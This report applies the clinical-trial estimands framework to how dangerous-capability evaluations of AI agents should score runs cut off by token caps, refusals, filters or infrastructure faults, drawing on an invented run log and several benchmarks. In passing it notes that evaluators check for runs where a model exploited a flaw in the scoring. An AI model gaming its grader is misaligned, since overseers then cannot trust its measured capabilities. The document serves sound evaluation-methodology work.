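# What success rate should a dangerous-capability evaluation report when some runs do not finish?

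## What is an estimand, and why does an unfinished run call for one?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can carry out tasks that would help someone do serious harm, such as breaking into a computer network or writing a workable laboratory protocol for a virus. AI laboratories and government institutes run these tests, usually by letting the system attempt each task many times and counting its successes. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from a Washington think tank, describes the underlying question as what a model can enable a particular actor, or in some cases the model itself, to accomplish. The answer helps laboratories decide whether to release a model. Their safety frameworks set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the laboratory has to add stronger protections, and an understated success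 rate can make a dangerous model appear to be below the threshold.

A run is one attempt by one system at one task, also called a trial, a sample or an episode. The task supplies the inputs and a criterion for success. The system is a model inside a scaffold (or harness), the software that gives the model tools, memory and a loop in which to act. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes that testing an "agent" always means testing the scaffold and model together. The evaluators also set a token budget, which limits how much text the system may read and write in one run, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words). Once the run stops, a grader (a script, a second model or a human expert) checks the result. Where possible, the grader checks the state of the environment and ignores the system's own account. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent may say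 it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

According to CSIS, prompts, tools, scaffolds, time and the user's expertise substantially change measured performance. Evaluators therefore work on elicitation, the search for a set-up that brings out a model's best performance.

Many runs end without an answer. The system may use up its token budget partway through the work. It may refuse the task, or a filter may block its output; training and filters that have this effect are called safeguards. Or the test machinery may break because a connection drops or the container (the sealed-off environment in which the system works) crashes, which evaluators call an infrastructure fault. An unfinished run is one in which the system refuses the task, or one that ends before the system submits an answer or chooses to stop.

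From here on, this report uses an invented example. A laboratory starts 200 runs of one system on a set of hacking tasks, all with the same token budget, and logs the following results.

| How the run ended | Runs |
|---|---|
| The system solved the task | 40 |
| The system finished with a wrong answer | 60 |
| The run hit the token cap | 50 |
| The model refused, or a filter blocked it | 20 |
| An infrastructure fault ended the run | 30 |
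| All runs started | 200 |

The 40 are uncontroversial, but laboratories could treat the 100 runs in the last three categories differently. One laboratory might report the raw success rate, which divides successes by all runs started and so counts every unfinished run as a failure. Another might report the conditional success rate, which divides successes by finished runs only. A third might report a budget-adjusted success rate, the share of runs solved within a stated amount of tokens, time or money. All three rates can be calculated correctly from the same log, but they measure different things, and a reader who sees only a percentage cannot tell which rate it is.

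### The target, the method and the number

In everyday use, "the success rate" can mean any of three things that statisticians distinguish. The estimand is the exact quantity a study sets out to estimate, fixed before anyone analyses the data. The estimator is the calculation used to estimate that quantity from the data, and the estimate is the resulting number.

Overlooking this distinction can mislead readers about what a study estimated. *The estimands framework* (Kahan, Hindley and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial that compared the asthma drug dupilumab with a placebo. The outcome was FEV1, the volume of air a patient can force out in one second, at week 12. Some patients stopped taking dupilumab early, and some needed rescue treatment when their asthma flared up. The investigators described their analysis as "intention to treat", which most readers would take to mean the effect of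 the drug whether or not patients stopped or needed rescue. But they had also treated every measurement after those events as missing, and their statistical model implicitly filled the gaps. The analysis therefore estimated the effect of dupilumab if everybody had kept taking it and nobody had received rescue treatment. Readers could discover this only if they understood how a mixed model for repeated measures works. The same problem can arise in an evaluation, where one line of code that drops every run with an error status can determine what the published percentage means.

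In medicine, the estimand framework came out of a dispute about missing data. Drury, Bartlett and colleagues (2024), in *The Estimands Framework and Causal Inference*, trace it to a 2010 report by the US National Research Council, which criticised how trials handled missing outcomes and insisted that they define the estimand first. Regulators then led a working group under the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which sets common technical requirements for medicines. The group produced ICH's *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials*, adopted on 20 November 2019 and known as E9(R1) because it extends an older guideline called E9. It tells drug developers to state the objective, then define the estimand, and only then choose the estimator, so that the choice of data and method does not determine the question.

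*Evaluating how clear the questions being investigated in randomised trials are*, a systematic review, found that 242 trials (95% of those reviewed) reported at least one event that could affect how to interpret the outcome. Only four trials stated how their research question dealt with such events. The reviewers could work this out from the methods for another 121, but not for about half of the trials.

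Binette and Reiter (2024), in *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations*, have already adapted the ICH framework to the evaluation of machine learning models in general. One of their examples is an evaluation Binette had worked on, of a system that groups patent records by inventor. Human annotators built the "true" groups by correcting the system's own predictions, so they tended to leave its less obvious mistakes in place. The resulting score measured agreement with a version of the output from which people had removed the glaring errors, not accuracy against the truth. Binette and Reiter think this agreement was a perfectly useful quantity, and that the evaluators should have declared it as the estimand instead of mentioning a possible bias as a caveat. Their paper covers missing labels and other data problems, but it mentions events that interrupt a study only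 in passing, with medical examples. Applying ICH's treatment of such events to unfinished runs is an argument by analogy that none of the clinical authors makes, and it needs to be justified case by case.

### The attributes of an estimand

ICH builds an estimand out of a few attributes. Each has a fairly natural counterpart in an evaluation.

| Attribute | In a drug trial | In a dangerous-capability evaluation |
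|---|---|---|
| Treatment | The drug, its dose and schedule, and the alternative | The model, scaffold, tools, prompts and token budget, with safeguards on or off |
| Population | The patients whom the question concerns | The tasks that the question concerns, and the attempts at them |
| Variable | What investigators measure in each patient | What the grader records for each run |
| Summary measure | For example, a difference in means or a ratio of risks | For example, the share of runs solved |
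| Intercurrent events | What the question assumes about patients who stop, switch or die | What the question assumes about runs that hit the cap, meet a refusal or break |

An intercurrent event is something that happens after the start and changes what the outcome means, or whether an outcome exists at all. Sources disagree about whether the handling of these events is a separate attribute of an estimand. Kahan and colleagues and Drury and colleagues count five attributes. Hernán, Stensrud and colleagues (2026), in *Estimand frameworks for causal inference in clinical research and regulatory decision making*, read the ICH guideline as having four, with the five "strategies" for intercurrent events alongside them. Their substantive objection is that ICH has investigators list intercurrent events before fully describing the treatment, even though the full description determines which events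 are intercurrent. If the treatment is "take the drug, and stop if serious side effects appear", a patient who stops because of serious side effects has followed the treatment exactly. A very similar point applies to token budgets.

The summary measure needs more care than it usually gets. Anthropic calculates that a system that solves a task in 75% of runs will succeed in all three of three runs about 42% of the time. By the same arithmetic, it will succeed in at least one of three about 98% of the time. Which figure matters depends on whether the imagined attacker can try again.

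The population attribute also involves a choice that is easy to miss, and there is guidance on it written for AI. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3), by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues. It separates two estimands that a single accuracy figure tends to blur. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the particular questions in the test, while generalized accuracy is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. The point estimate can be much the same for both, but the uncertainty differs because generalized accuracy treats the test questions as a sample from that wider universe.

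Keller and colleagues tested 22 language models on three benchmarks. According to *New Report*, NIST's own summary, the usual standard error (the spread of the scores divided by the square root of the number of questions) gives intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy but valid for generalized accuracy. Some pairs of models differ significantly on benchmark accuracy but not on generalized accuracy. The publication also recommends generalized linear mixed models, a type of regression that treats each question's difficulty as a random draw. These narrow the intervals further but require extra assumptions.

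A capability threshold concerns an ability, not a list of tasks, so a safety decision normally needs generalized accuracy. The mix of tasks can even change which of two systems looks stronger. In a test of formatting instructions that Binette and Reiter describe, Llama 2 7b beat a Mistral model on easy questions, 88% to 80%, but lost on hard ones, 36% to 45%. The score an unfinished run should get depends instead on the last attribute in the table.

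### Five strategies for an interruption

ICH describes five strategies for handling intercurrent events, and each defines a different research question. Investigators can use different strategies for different events in the same trial, so an evaluation can also use different strategies for the ledger's 50 capped runs, 20 refusals and 30 faults.

Under a *composite* strategy, the event becomes part of the outcome. ICH's example is a patient who stops taking a drug because of its toxicity. If the outcome is already recorded as success or failure, stopping counts as failure. The equivalent for evaluations is to count an unfinished run as a failed run. *Group of Skills* (2026), a paper on agents that draw on a library of stored skills, does this with timeouts. The rule requires no guess about what would have happened later, but it can make the meaning of "failure" unclear. ICH wants a score of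 "failure" to reflect a real lack of benefit, and Fleming, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *A Perspective on the Appropriate Implementation of ICH E9(R1) Addendum Strategies*, object to the toxicity example because a patient may go on benefiting from a drug after stopping it. They would keep the composite strategy for events that are bad outcomes in their own right, such as death, amputation or an organ transplant. Hitting a cap is not much like these events, because the run may have been one command short of a working exploit.

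A *treatment policy* strategy uses the measured outcome whether or not the event took place. *A narrative review of estimands in drug development and regulatory evaluation* illustrates it with a pain trial whose protocol forbids extra painkillers. Some patients take them anyway, and the investigators use those patients' pain scores as measured. For an unfinished run, this means grading whatever state the run left behind. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), a study of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of technical tasks in a computer terminal, graded timed-out runs this way, and 11.8% of them passed. A composite rule would have scored all of these as failures, so the choice of strategy changes the success rate for the same runs.

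However, this strategy requires something to grade. ICH rules it out for terminal events such as death, because no value exists afterwards. Much the same is true of a run whose container crashed and lost its disk. It is also true of a run in which the system had to submit a password and never did, unless the evaluators are willing to search the transcript for it.

Under a *hypothetical* strategy, the estimand is the outcome that would have occurred without the event. The asthma trial implicitly used this strategy. In an evaluation, the outcome is whether the run would have solved the task without the interruption. ICH wants investigators to specify the scenario, because "if the patient does not take additional medication" could refer to a world without the medication or to a patient who does not need it. "If the run had not hit the cap" is just as ambiguous, since it could mean a larger budget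 or a more efficient system that finishes within the old one. A refusal leaves even more room for ambiguity, because the scenario might be the same model with its filters off, a version trained without refusals, or a user who has found a wording that gets through.

Some hypothetical questions are more worth asking than others. ICH sees value in asking how a drug would perform if no rescue medication were available. It sees much less value in asking how patients who stopped because of side effects would have fared if they had continued, since being unable to tolerate a treatment may itself be evidence against a good outcome. An evaluator could similarly see little value in asking how a run would have ended without the token cap if the model spent its last million tokens repeating one failed command, since it was already making no progress.

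With a *while on treatment* strategy, investigators look only at what happened before the event. ICH's example is a drug that relieves symptoms in terminally ill patients, which investigators can judge by the patient's symptoms up to death. Evaluators can likewise score a run's progress up to the interruption. *Big Enough to Break Out* (2026) tracks agents that carry out penetration tests (authorised attempts to break into a system). It scores runs against two targets, Bob and Tr0ll, with fixed checklists of subtasks, so the result shows how far the agent got.

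Hernán and colleagues regard this strategy as a confusion, because "Use only the data from before the event" is an instruction about what to do with data (an estimator) and leaves the quantity of interest unstated. Kahan and colleagues imagine that lung function declines over time in both arms of the asthma trial, and that patients on dupilumab drop out sooner. Their last measurements would then come from earlier, healthier weeks, making the drug look better than it is. In a hacking task, scores rise over time instead, because progress accumulates. A run cut off after ten minutes will score below one cut off after an hour even if the same system produced both. ICH therefore asks for information about when the events occurred alongside any estimate of this kind.

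The last strategy, *principal stratum*, changes the population. Investigators ask about a drug's effect among patients who would be able to tolerate it, or about the severity of infection among people who would catch the disease despite a vaccine. ICH warns against substituting the patients who did tolerate the drug or catch the disease. For an evaluation, the stratum is the set of attempts that would finish. Hernán and colleagues describe a related confusion between the effect *if everybody had adhered* to a treatment and the effect *among those who adhered*. Likewise, the success rate if every run had finished is a different quantity from the success rate among the runs that finished.

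Evaluators who test one system under one set of conditions can see which attempts belong to the stratum, because the attempts that would finish are the ones that did. If they compare two systems, the relevant group is the attempts that both would finish, and they cannot identify those from the logs.

### Which outcomes are missing?

ICH distinguishes intercurrent events from missing data, and much of the framework's practical value comes from this distinction. A patient who stops taking the drug but stays in the trial has had an intercurrent event. Investigators can still measure her, but they have to decide how to interpret the measurement. If a patient withdraws from the trial, her later outcomes go unmeasured. ICH defines missing data as data that would be meaningful for a given estimand but were not collected, so whether data are missing depends on the estimand. For example, if no one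 records a pain score after a patient switches drugs, that score is missing under a treatment policy estimand, but not under one that concerns only the time before the switch.

If the evaluators define the treatment as this model in this scaffold with two million tokens, then each of the 50 capped runs, having spent its tokens without solving the task, received the full treatment. Its observed outcome is failure, so no outcome is missing and there is no intercurrent event to handle. ICH allows the equivalent in a drug trial. If the treatment is drug A on top of background therapy B, "dosed as required", then a change in the dose of B is no longer an intercurrent event. Hernán and colleagues' point about the order of work also matters here, because describing the treatment properly first eliminates some of the awkward cases.

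Suppose instead that the evaluators want to know what the model could do with unlimited tokens. The cap is then only the point at which they stopped watching. This resembles administrative censoring in a survival trial, where the study closes while some patients are still alive. The investigators know that those patients lived at least until the closing date, and the evaluators know that a capped run would have needed more than two million tokens to solve the task. The analogy is imperfect because every patient eventually dies, whereas some runs would not solve the task on any budget. But ICH treats administrative censoring as a missing-data problem that the analysis has to address, and under this estimand the capped runs belong in the same category, even though their log entries are the same whichever estimand is chosen.

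How to count a refusal similarly depends on the question. If the treatment includes the safeguards, a refused run is an observed failure to do harm, but if the question is about the model's underlying ability, the refusal prevents the evaluators from observing that ability.

The 30 infrastructure faults are the clearest candidates for missing data, because hardly anyone wants an estimate of a model's hacking ability to depend on the evaluator's network connection. Current practice mostly treats them that way. *Group of Skills* leaves infrastructure failures out of its averages and does not impute them (fill in estimated values). *Big Enough to Break Out* does not count runs aborted by an outside problem as agent failures. In *Benchmarks as Software*, the infrastructure errors filtered out before the analysis made up roughly 27% of runs. ICH warns that a high proportion of missing data may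 undermine a result, because the analysis then depends on untestable assumptions. Worst-case bounds can show how much the missing outcomes matter. They are the lowest and highest possible rates, found by counting every unknown outcome first as a failure and then as a success.

It also matters who decides that a run was "lost", because the recorded reason can be wrong. ICH recommends collecting informative reasons for missing data, and notes that investigators may record "loss to follow-up" when a patient actually gave up because the drug was not working. Evaluation logs can contain the same kind of error. If an agent fills the container's memory with a badly written scan and the container dies, the failure may well be logged as a "sandbox error" even though the agent caused it. *Big Enough to Break Out* includes failure of the target machine among its outside problems, but in a hacking test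 evaluators have to check whether the agent brought the target down.

### How far the clinical cautions carry over

Fleming and colleagues, a group of seven that includes three US Food and Drug Administration staff, think the framework is being misused. In their experience, many trials now cite ICH to justify using a hypothetical, while-on-treatment or principal stratum strategy for their main analysis. They think the main analysis should nearly always use the treatment policy strategy, combined with a composite outcome for events such as death, and that the other strategies should play a supporting role.

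They argue, in part, that the event and the outcome are rarely independent. In EXSCEL, a trial of the diabetes drug exenatide, patients who stopped their assigned treatment had major cardiovascular events over the next 30 days at roughly five to ten times the rate of patients who stayed on it. An analysis that ended when patients stopped treatment would have missed those events. They also imagine a trial in which three quarters of the patients are vigorous and one quarter frail, and no baseline measurement tells them apart. The drug's only effect is to harm the frail patients, who promptly stop taking it and get worse. A while-on-treatment analysis then compares mostly vigorous patients on the drug with a mixture of both kinds on the control, so it misses the harm.

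Their other argument concerns randomisation. Because chance assigns patients to the two arms, any difference in outcome beyond chance comes from the treatment, but analysts lose that guarantee if they exclude patients for what happened later. Many dangerous-capability evaluations never had this guarantee, because they have a single arm, in which the laboratory tests one system and compares its success rate with a threshold. ICH states that its principles also apply to single-arm trials, but it defines an estimand as a comparison between treatments, so the definition needs some adapting to cover a single rate.

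Exclusions are no safer when there is only one arm. In a two-armed trial, an error that affects both arms about equally may partly cancel out in the comparison. Fleming and colleagues doubt that people should rely on this, and in EXSCEL it would have held only roughly, because the rise in risk for patients who later moved to an open-label drug of the same class was tenfold in the exenatide arm and sevenfold in the placebo arm. With a single rate, there is no second arm to offset the error, so any error the exclusions introduce carries over in full to the comparison with the threshold.

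Some studies of dangerous capabilities have two arms. CSIS mentions two. In one, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. The other, a laboratory trial with 153 participants, found no significant effect of AI on completing a multistage procedure. Participants in such studies can drop out or turn to other tools, so the clinical framework applies almost unchanged.

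Fleming and colleagues do allow exceptions that are directly relevant to infrastructure faults. They accept that a trial may disregard follow-up at Ukrainian sites after February 2022, because the war disrupted treatment and measurement in ways that were unrelated to the drug and would not occur in peacetime care. They accept a similar exclusion for the peaks of COVID-19 waves in HIV-prevention trials. But they reject it for patients hospitalised with COVID-19 in a trial of a drug that suppresses the immune system, because the drug itself could raise the risk of hospitalisation. The test is whether the interruption is independent of the treatment. A provider's outage that interrupts every run in progress passes this test, but crashes that occur mainly in long runs with heavy tool use probably do not.

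Evaluators can also restart a task from the same starting point, which physicians cannot do with a patient. Drury and colleagues describe the basic problem of causal inference: a patient has one potential outcome under the drug and another under the control, and only one can be observed. This is why Fleming and colleagues distrust hypothetical estimands, which rest on assumptions that trial data cannot check. An evaluator who wants to know what the 50 capped runs would have done with twice the tokens can rerun the same task in a fresh container with that budget. Because model outputs vary, a new run does not show what the old run would have done, but many new runs can be used to estimate the success rate under the larger budget, which is the quantity the estimand specifies.

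Retrying helps only if the conditions change. If long runs crash the test machinery and the evaluators retry until one finishes, they collect the short runs again. Some scenarios also can't be tested directly. An evaluator can switch off an output filter and measure the difference, but a version of the model trained without refusals may differ from the original in other ways, in which case its success rate would be an estimate for a somewhat different system.

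## Why do runs fail to finish, and how do evaluators count them now?

Evaluators mostly decide how to count an unfinished run based on what stopped it. Depending on the cause, they score the run as a failure, repeat it, or leave it out. But they do not all treat the same cause the same way.

### Where runs break off

The trouble can start in the system, the budget, the safeguards or the infrastructure.

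A system can end its own run by repeating a failed action, writing a command the scaffold cannot read, or launching a process that fills the container's memory. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AGIBenchmark*, tested 15 open-weight models on 24 synthetic tasks from travel, office work and software. Their scaffold ends a run after repeated identical actions or errors, and their rules also end a run when the model replies in prose without calling a tool. Some of those replies were final summaries of the work, so it is hard to tell whether the run was unfinished or the system had chosen to stop.

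Budgets limit tokens, turns, tool calls, time or money, and a run often has several of these limits. Zhu and colleagues allowed each run 48 requests, 64 tool calls and 98,304 output tokens, with at most 16,384 output tokens per request. They raised both output limits before the main study, after finding in trial runs that the old limits cut off successful work. Time limits are awkward because a run's speed depends on the server as well as the model. Zhu and colleagues based their time limits on the slowest model in the study, and no run reached them.

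Safeguards can be hard to spot in a log because a refusal can look like an ordinary reply, and a filter's intervention can look like a failed request.

Infrastructure faults come from the other systems a run depends on. *Benchmarks as Software*, the study of Terminal-Bench, lists crashed sandboxes, interruptions at the model provider, authentication errors and setup timeouts, all of which can happen before the agent produces any result.

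### How common is each cause?

Several benchmarks of coding and office work come with detailed counts of unfinished runs, though none is a dangerous-capability evaluation. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerate Bench*, asked agents to make scientific programs run faster and published an account of scored and unscored runs for eight agents on the benchmark's first version. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0 in which engineers kept the model, scaffold and tasks fixed and varied only the computing resources. The percentages from these studies have different denominators, so they cannot be added or ranked.

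| Dataset | Ending | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench trials before filtering (*Benchmarks as Software*) | Infrastructure error | Roughly 27% of all trials |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 at the default time limits (*Benchmarks as Software*) | Timeout | Over 50% of failed trials |
| Terminal-Bench timeouts that the graders scored (*Benchmarks as Software*) | Timeout, but the work passed | 11.8% of graded timeouts |
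| Terminal-Bench 2.0 on one company's cluster (Anthropic) | Infrastructure error, including memory kills | 5.8% of attempts under strict limits, 0.5% with no limits |
| *Accelerate Bench* 1.0, eight agents (Liu and colleagues) | API failure, cancellation or runtime error | 341 of 1,195 runs (29%) |
| *AGIBenchmark*, 15 models (Zhu and colleagues) | Limit on output or requests per run | 34 of 1,080 runs (3%) |
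| *AGIBenchmark*, 15 models (Zhu and colleagues) | Infrastructure fault | None of 1,080 runs |

The zero in the last row has at least two explanations. Zhu and colleagues served every model from machines they controlled, so no outside provider could fail or limit their requests. They also treat some endings that other evaluators might call faults as model behaviour, including 11 runs in which the server could not parse the model's tool call. Of their 1,080 runs, 823 ended with a submission and 165 with a reply in prose. The stuck detector ended 35, and 12 ended because the model's output was cut off before it had taken any action.

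On Terminal-Bench, timeouts made up 68% of failed trials under Anthropic's Claude Code scaffold and 18% under Google's Gemini CLI. Each scaffold ran different models, so the gap can't be attributed to the scaffold alone. Timeouts were the main outcome for several of the weakest agents, including ones built on Qwen 3.5 9B and GPT 5.4 mini. For agents like these, a low score at a fixed time limit mostly reflects timeouts, and *Benchmarks as Software* found that a longer limit let many of them solve more tasks.

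If graders passed 11.8% of the 50 capped runs in the invented log, successes would rise by about six, from 40 to 46, or from 20% to 23% of all runs.

The reasons runs fail to finish change as evaluators adjust their limits. Version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench gives every task eight hours, and frontier models now rarely or never time out. Most of the remaining errors are refusals and replies that exceed the output token limit. Claude Sonnet 5 still timed out sometimes. It used 21.6 billion tokens in its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5. The maintainers had not turned on a setting that allows longer outputs, which they say might have helped, so some of the model's unfinished runs may have resulted from a configuration choice.

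### Disputed endings

Evaluators disagree, for example, about how to score a run that the machine kills for using too much memory. Liu and colleagues count it as the agent's failure, while Anthropic counts it as an infrastructure error. Anthropic's engineers had been running Terminal-Bench on a cluster that killed a container as soon as it exceeded its memory allowance, so a brief spike in memory use could end a run that would otherwise have succeeded.

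The engineers then loosened the limits in steps. Up to about three times the specified resources, the error rate fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the success rate did not change significantly (p = 0.40). Most of the runs that had been crashing would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, the error rate fell by another 1.6 percentage points, while the success rate rose by almost 4. The extra resources now let the agent try approaches that had been impossible, such as installing large software packages. From the strictest setting to the loosest, the success rate rose by 6 percentage points.

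One task in the experiment asks for a Bayesian network, a type of statistical model. Some AI models begin by installing the standard Python data science packages, and under tight limits the container runs out of memory before they write any of the solution. Others write the mathematics from scratch and stay within the limit. A memory limit therefore works much like a token budget. Running out of memory is an observed failure if the treatment includes a machine of a stated size, but a fault in the test if the evaluators never meant memory to matter.

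The environment can also cause the crash. *Benchmarks as Software* describes repairs that the company Z.ai made to Terminal-Bench 2.0 so that its tasks would run properly under Claude Code. A missing system package had been crashing the agent. In another task, the container exposed so many processor cores that the agent's parallel builds ran out of memory. Z.ai reports that the environment repairs alone raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%. An evaluator who saw only "agent crashed" in the log would have attributed those failures to the agent.

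The label matters more when it applies to more runs. Suppose that ten of the 30 infrastructure faults in the invented log were memory kills, and that the evaluators exclude faults and score everything else. The success rate is 40 out of 170, or 23.5%, if memory kills count as faults, and 40 out of 180, or 22.2%, if they count as the agent's failures.

A second disagreement concerns the software between the model and its tools. In *AGIBenchmark*, 64 of the 72 runs by Nemotron-3-nano, a small model, ended with a reply that the server software treated as prose. In 60 of these runs, the reply was a tool call in a format that the server did not recognise. The server did parse tool calls in 202 of the model's 277 replies. Zhu and colleagues counted the runs as failures because they had fixed their rule in advance, but they say that the model's results mainly describe its compatibility with that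 version of the server. The model completed none of the 24 baseline tasks. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, readers could mistake a zero like this for evidence of safety, although someone with a different parser might get a working agent from the same model.

Amar (2026), in *MANGO Arena*, describes how failed requests can be mistaken for misbehaviour. In this simulation, four AI agents each run one company in a supply chain, and the software records every attempt to break the rules. Each model made 288 decisions. In the first round, 22 requests to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed because the output hit a cap of 4,000 tokens, and 8 requests to GPT-6 Luna failed because the account had exceeded its rate limit. The software treated each failure as an invalid order, so it placed no order for the company that period and logged a rule violation. These false violations would have far outnumbered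 the real ones, because each of these two models had only one violation in the results Amar eventually reported.

Amar then raised the cap to 12,000 tokens and slowed the requests down. The rate-limit failures disappeared, but seven DeepSeek requests still failed. Each used all 12,000 tokens on hidden reasoning and returned no visible answer. These could be budget failures, because the cap ended the reasoning, or system failures, because the model did not answer ordinary prompts. Amar thinks a larger cap would probably not help. The software now records failed requests separately from violations, and Amar recommends reporting a separate count of cases where "the agent never decided".

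Amar also warns against blaming too much on the infrastructure, as an earlier draft did when it attributed Luna's odd first-round results to failed requests. The games with a simulated factory fire had no failed requests in either round, yet one measure of instability went from 8.0 to 134.2 when Amar repeated a game with the same settings, so the model's own randomness was enough to produce the difference.

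Failures caused by safeguards can be just as hard to separate from infrastructure failures. In the second version of *Accelerate Bench*, the provider's safety filters stopped three runs of Claude Opus 5.5, flagging them as cybersecurity or biology. The tasks were to speed up programs for simplifying graphs, searching for pulsars and simulating plasma. Claude Code normally passes a flagged request to an older Claude model and continues, but Liu and colleagues had routed every request to the model under test, so the fallback could not work and the runs ended.

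They count the three runs as failures, which gives Opus 5.5 a score of 59.4%. The score is the average share of running time saved, with failures counted as zero. On its other 29 tasks, Opus 5.5 scores 65.6%. Using Claude Sonnet 5.5's results for the missing three would make the overall score 65.2%. Other evaluators of commercial models handle such runs differently. According to Liu and colleagues, the testing company Vals AI publishes one score that uses the fallback model's results and another that counts those tasks as failures, while an index from Artificial Analysis scores a run completed by a fallback model like any other.

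Even a correctly labelled ending may not be repeatable. One of the operators who collected data for *AGIBenchmark* accidentally ran eleven episodes twice with the same random seeds. The three pairs run on one rented machine matched token for token. The other eight pairs, whose two runs used different versions of the graphics driver, all differed, and in three of them the recorded reason for ending differed too. A run recorded as "hit the output limit" might therefore have ended differently on another machine.

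### Rules for counting

When a limit stops a run, some evaluators grade the work left behind and others discard it. *MathlibPR* (2026), a benchmark on proposed changes to a library of formal mathematics, marks the run invalid and does not try to recover partial output. Its time limit is 900 seconds for OpenAI's Codex, 300 for Claude Code and 180 for models without an agent scaffold. The longer limit did not favour Codex, because none of its completed runs took more than 300 seconds.

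*ClawEnvKit* (2026), a toolkit that generates test environments for agents, scores unfinished runs in two ways, depending on which timer expires. Each task has two 300-second timers, one on the container and one on the agent's loop. If the container timer expires, the software kills the container and the run scores zero. If the loop timer expires, the grader scores the partial work. The same work can therefore earn some credit or none. A third timer limits the model that judges the work. If the judge takes more than 30 seconds, the software enters a neutral score of 0.5, whether or not the agent succeeded.

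Other evaluators repeat the run. Liu and colleagues replace a run stopped by an infrastructure or API failure. They choose the replacement in advance and use its result whatever it is. Zhu and colleagues allow one rerun with the same seed and keep both records. They planned to report worst-case bounds if the rerun also could not be scored, but no run needed them. They count a run that exhausts its budget as an observed failure, which matches an estimand that includes the budget in the treatment.

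*HippoCamp* (2026), a benchmark of agents that work with the files on a personal computer, goes further and also reruns timeouts, empty answers and answers the software cannot parse. It never reruns a wrong answer. Giving another chance to agents that run out of time, but not to those that answer wrongly, can bias the success rate.

Evaluators can also remove whole tasks. *Self-Programmed Execution for Language Model Agents* (O'Connor, 2026) keeps timeouts and other errors in the denominator, but removes one of 32 software-repair tasks for every model because the task's container would not build. This removal is fairly harmless because the failure had nothing to do with any of the models.

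Removal is riskier when the systems' own behaviour triggers it. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, tested agents on 507 business tasks with 20 attempts at each. Their success rate is the share of all attempts that passed every check. However, while building the benchmark, they had removed tasks that agents repeatedly failed to finish, so the rate covers tasks that agents tend to finish.

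Terminal-Bench 4.0 similarly dropped two tasks because models refused them. Dropping refused tasks may be sensible in a general coding benchmark, but in a dangerous-capability evaluation it would tend to remove the tasks that the evaluation exists to test.

*QuickScope* (2026) counts timeouts, failed generations and unreadable answers as correct, the reverse of the usual convention. The method searches for questions that a model gets wrong, and the rule is meant to keep technical errors from misdirecting that search. Timeouts were negligible for both models tested, so the rule had little effect there. The most cautious way to count unfinished runs depends on the evaluation's aim. Counting them as failures exaggerates a model's weaknesses when evaluators are looking for weaknesses, and can hide a dangerous ability when they are trying to rule one out.

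In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the independent evaluator METR estimates how long a task an AI agent can complete with a given reliability, measuring length by the time a human expert needs. The tasks include cybersecurity and AI research.

| Source | When a run hits a limit | When the machinery fails |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Score the program left at the timeout | Replace the run |
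| Zhu and colleagues | Score the final state | Rerun once, then report bounds |
| *Benchmarks as Software* | Grade the state left behind | Filter the run out of the failure analysis |
| O'Connor | Keep the run in the denominator | Keep errors in the denominator, but drop a task that cannot be built |
| Li and colleagues | Require every check to pass | Remove tasks with broken tools beforehand |
| *HippoCamp* | Rerun after a hard timeout | Rerun |
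| *ClawEnvKit* | Score zero or grade partial work, depending on the timer | Retry model requests up to five times |
| *MathlibPR* | Mark invalid and discard partial output | Retry requests to plain models up to three times |
| *QuickScope* | Count as correct | Count failed generations as correct |
| METR | Check whether the token budget was sufficient | Restart the run |

### Spurious and real failures

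METR's procedure distinguishes "spurious failures" from real ones, whichever of the four causes produced them. Before the main test, METR staff try the model on a small development set of tasks, choose a scaffold, and make adjustments to deal with spurious failures. A failure is spurious if it reveals little about what the model can do and a simple repair would remove it on almost any task. A real failure has no obvious repair, as when a model misunderstands a difficult technical idea. The distinction suits dangerous-capability evaluations because a determined attacker would make the simple repairs too.

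By this standard, the tool calls that the server could not parse look spurious, since a better parser would help on every task. Refusals may also be spurious if a little extra training would remove them. The seven DeepSeek requests are harder to classify, because forcing the model to answer sooner might let them finish but worsen its answers on problems that need long reasoning.

An evaluator who finds a spurious failure can fix the cause and rerun the task, patch the fault and let the run continue, or count the run as a success. Rerunning gives the cleanest record but takes the most time and compute when runs are long. Counting the run as a success is the most cautious choice if the question is whether the model might be dangerous, but it credits the model with work nobody has seen it do.

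Continuing an interrupted run saves money, but it can give the agent more time than the stated budget allows. On the first version of *Accelerate Bench*, Liu and colleagues let some interrupted runs resume with their session history intact and gave each continuation a new eight-hour limit instead of the time that remained. In an earlier set of 842 runs, 91 were continuations. Including the runs they continued, their median total time was 2.92 hours, but ten took more than eight hours.

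For the main test, METR launches six independent runs of each task, each with a token limit and a time limit. These runs, about 1,000 in total, should in theory take about a day, but METR often has to restart some because the infrastructure breaks or the tasks need fixing. Staff then check whether the model had enough tokens and look for runs in which it exploited a flaw in the scoring. The whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

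## What question does the raw success rate answer?

The raw success rate for the invented log is 40 out of 200, or 20%. In the clinical framework, this is a composite estimand, because it counts capped runs, refusals and crashed containers as what ICH calls "another mode of failure".

The raw rate therefore describes how often this system succeeds with this scaffold, token budget, set of safeguards and test machinery. All of these, including the machinery, are part of the treatment. If a laboratory moved its tests to a more reliable cluster, the raw rate could rise even though the model had not changed.

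### Two factors in one percentage

If a run has to finish in order to succeed, the raw rate is a product:

raw success rate = share of runs that finish × success rate among finished runs

In the invented log, 100 of the 200 runs finished and 40 of those solved the task, so the raw rate is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Very different systems can have the same raw rate.

| System | Runs that finish | Success among finished runs | Raw success rate |
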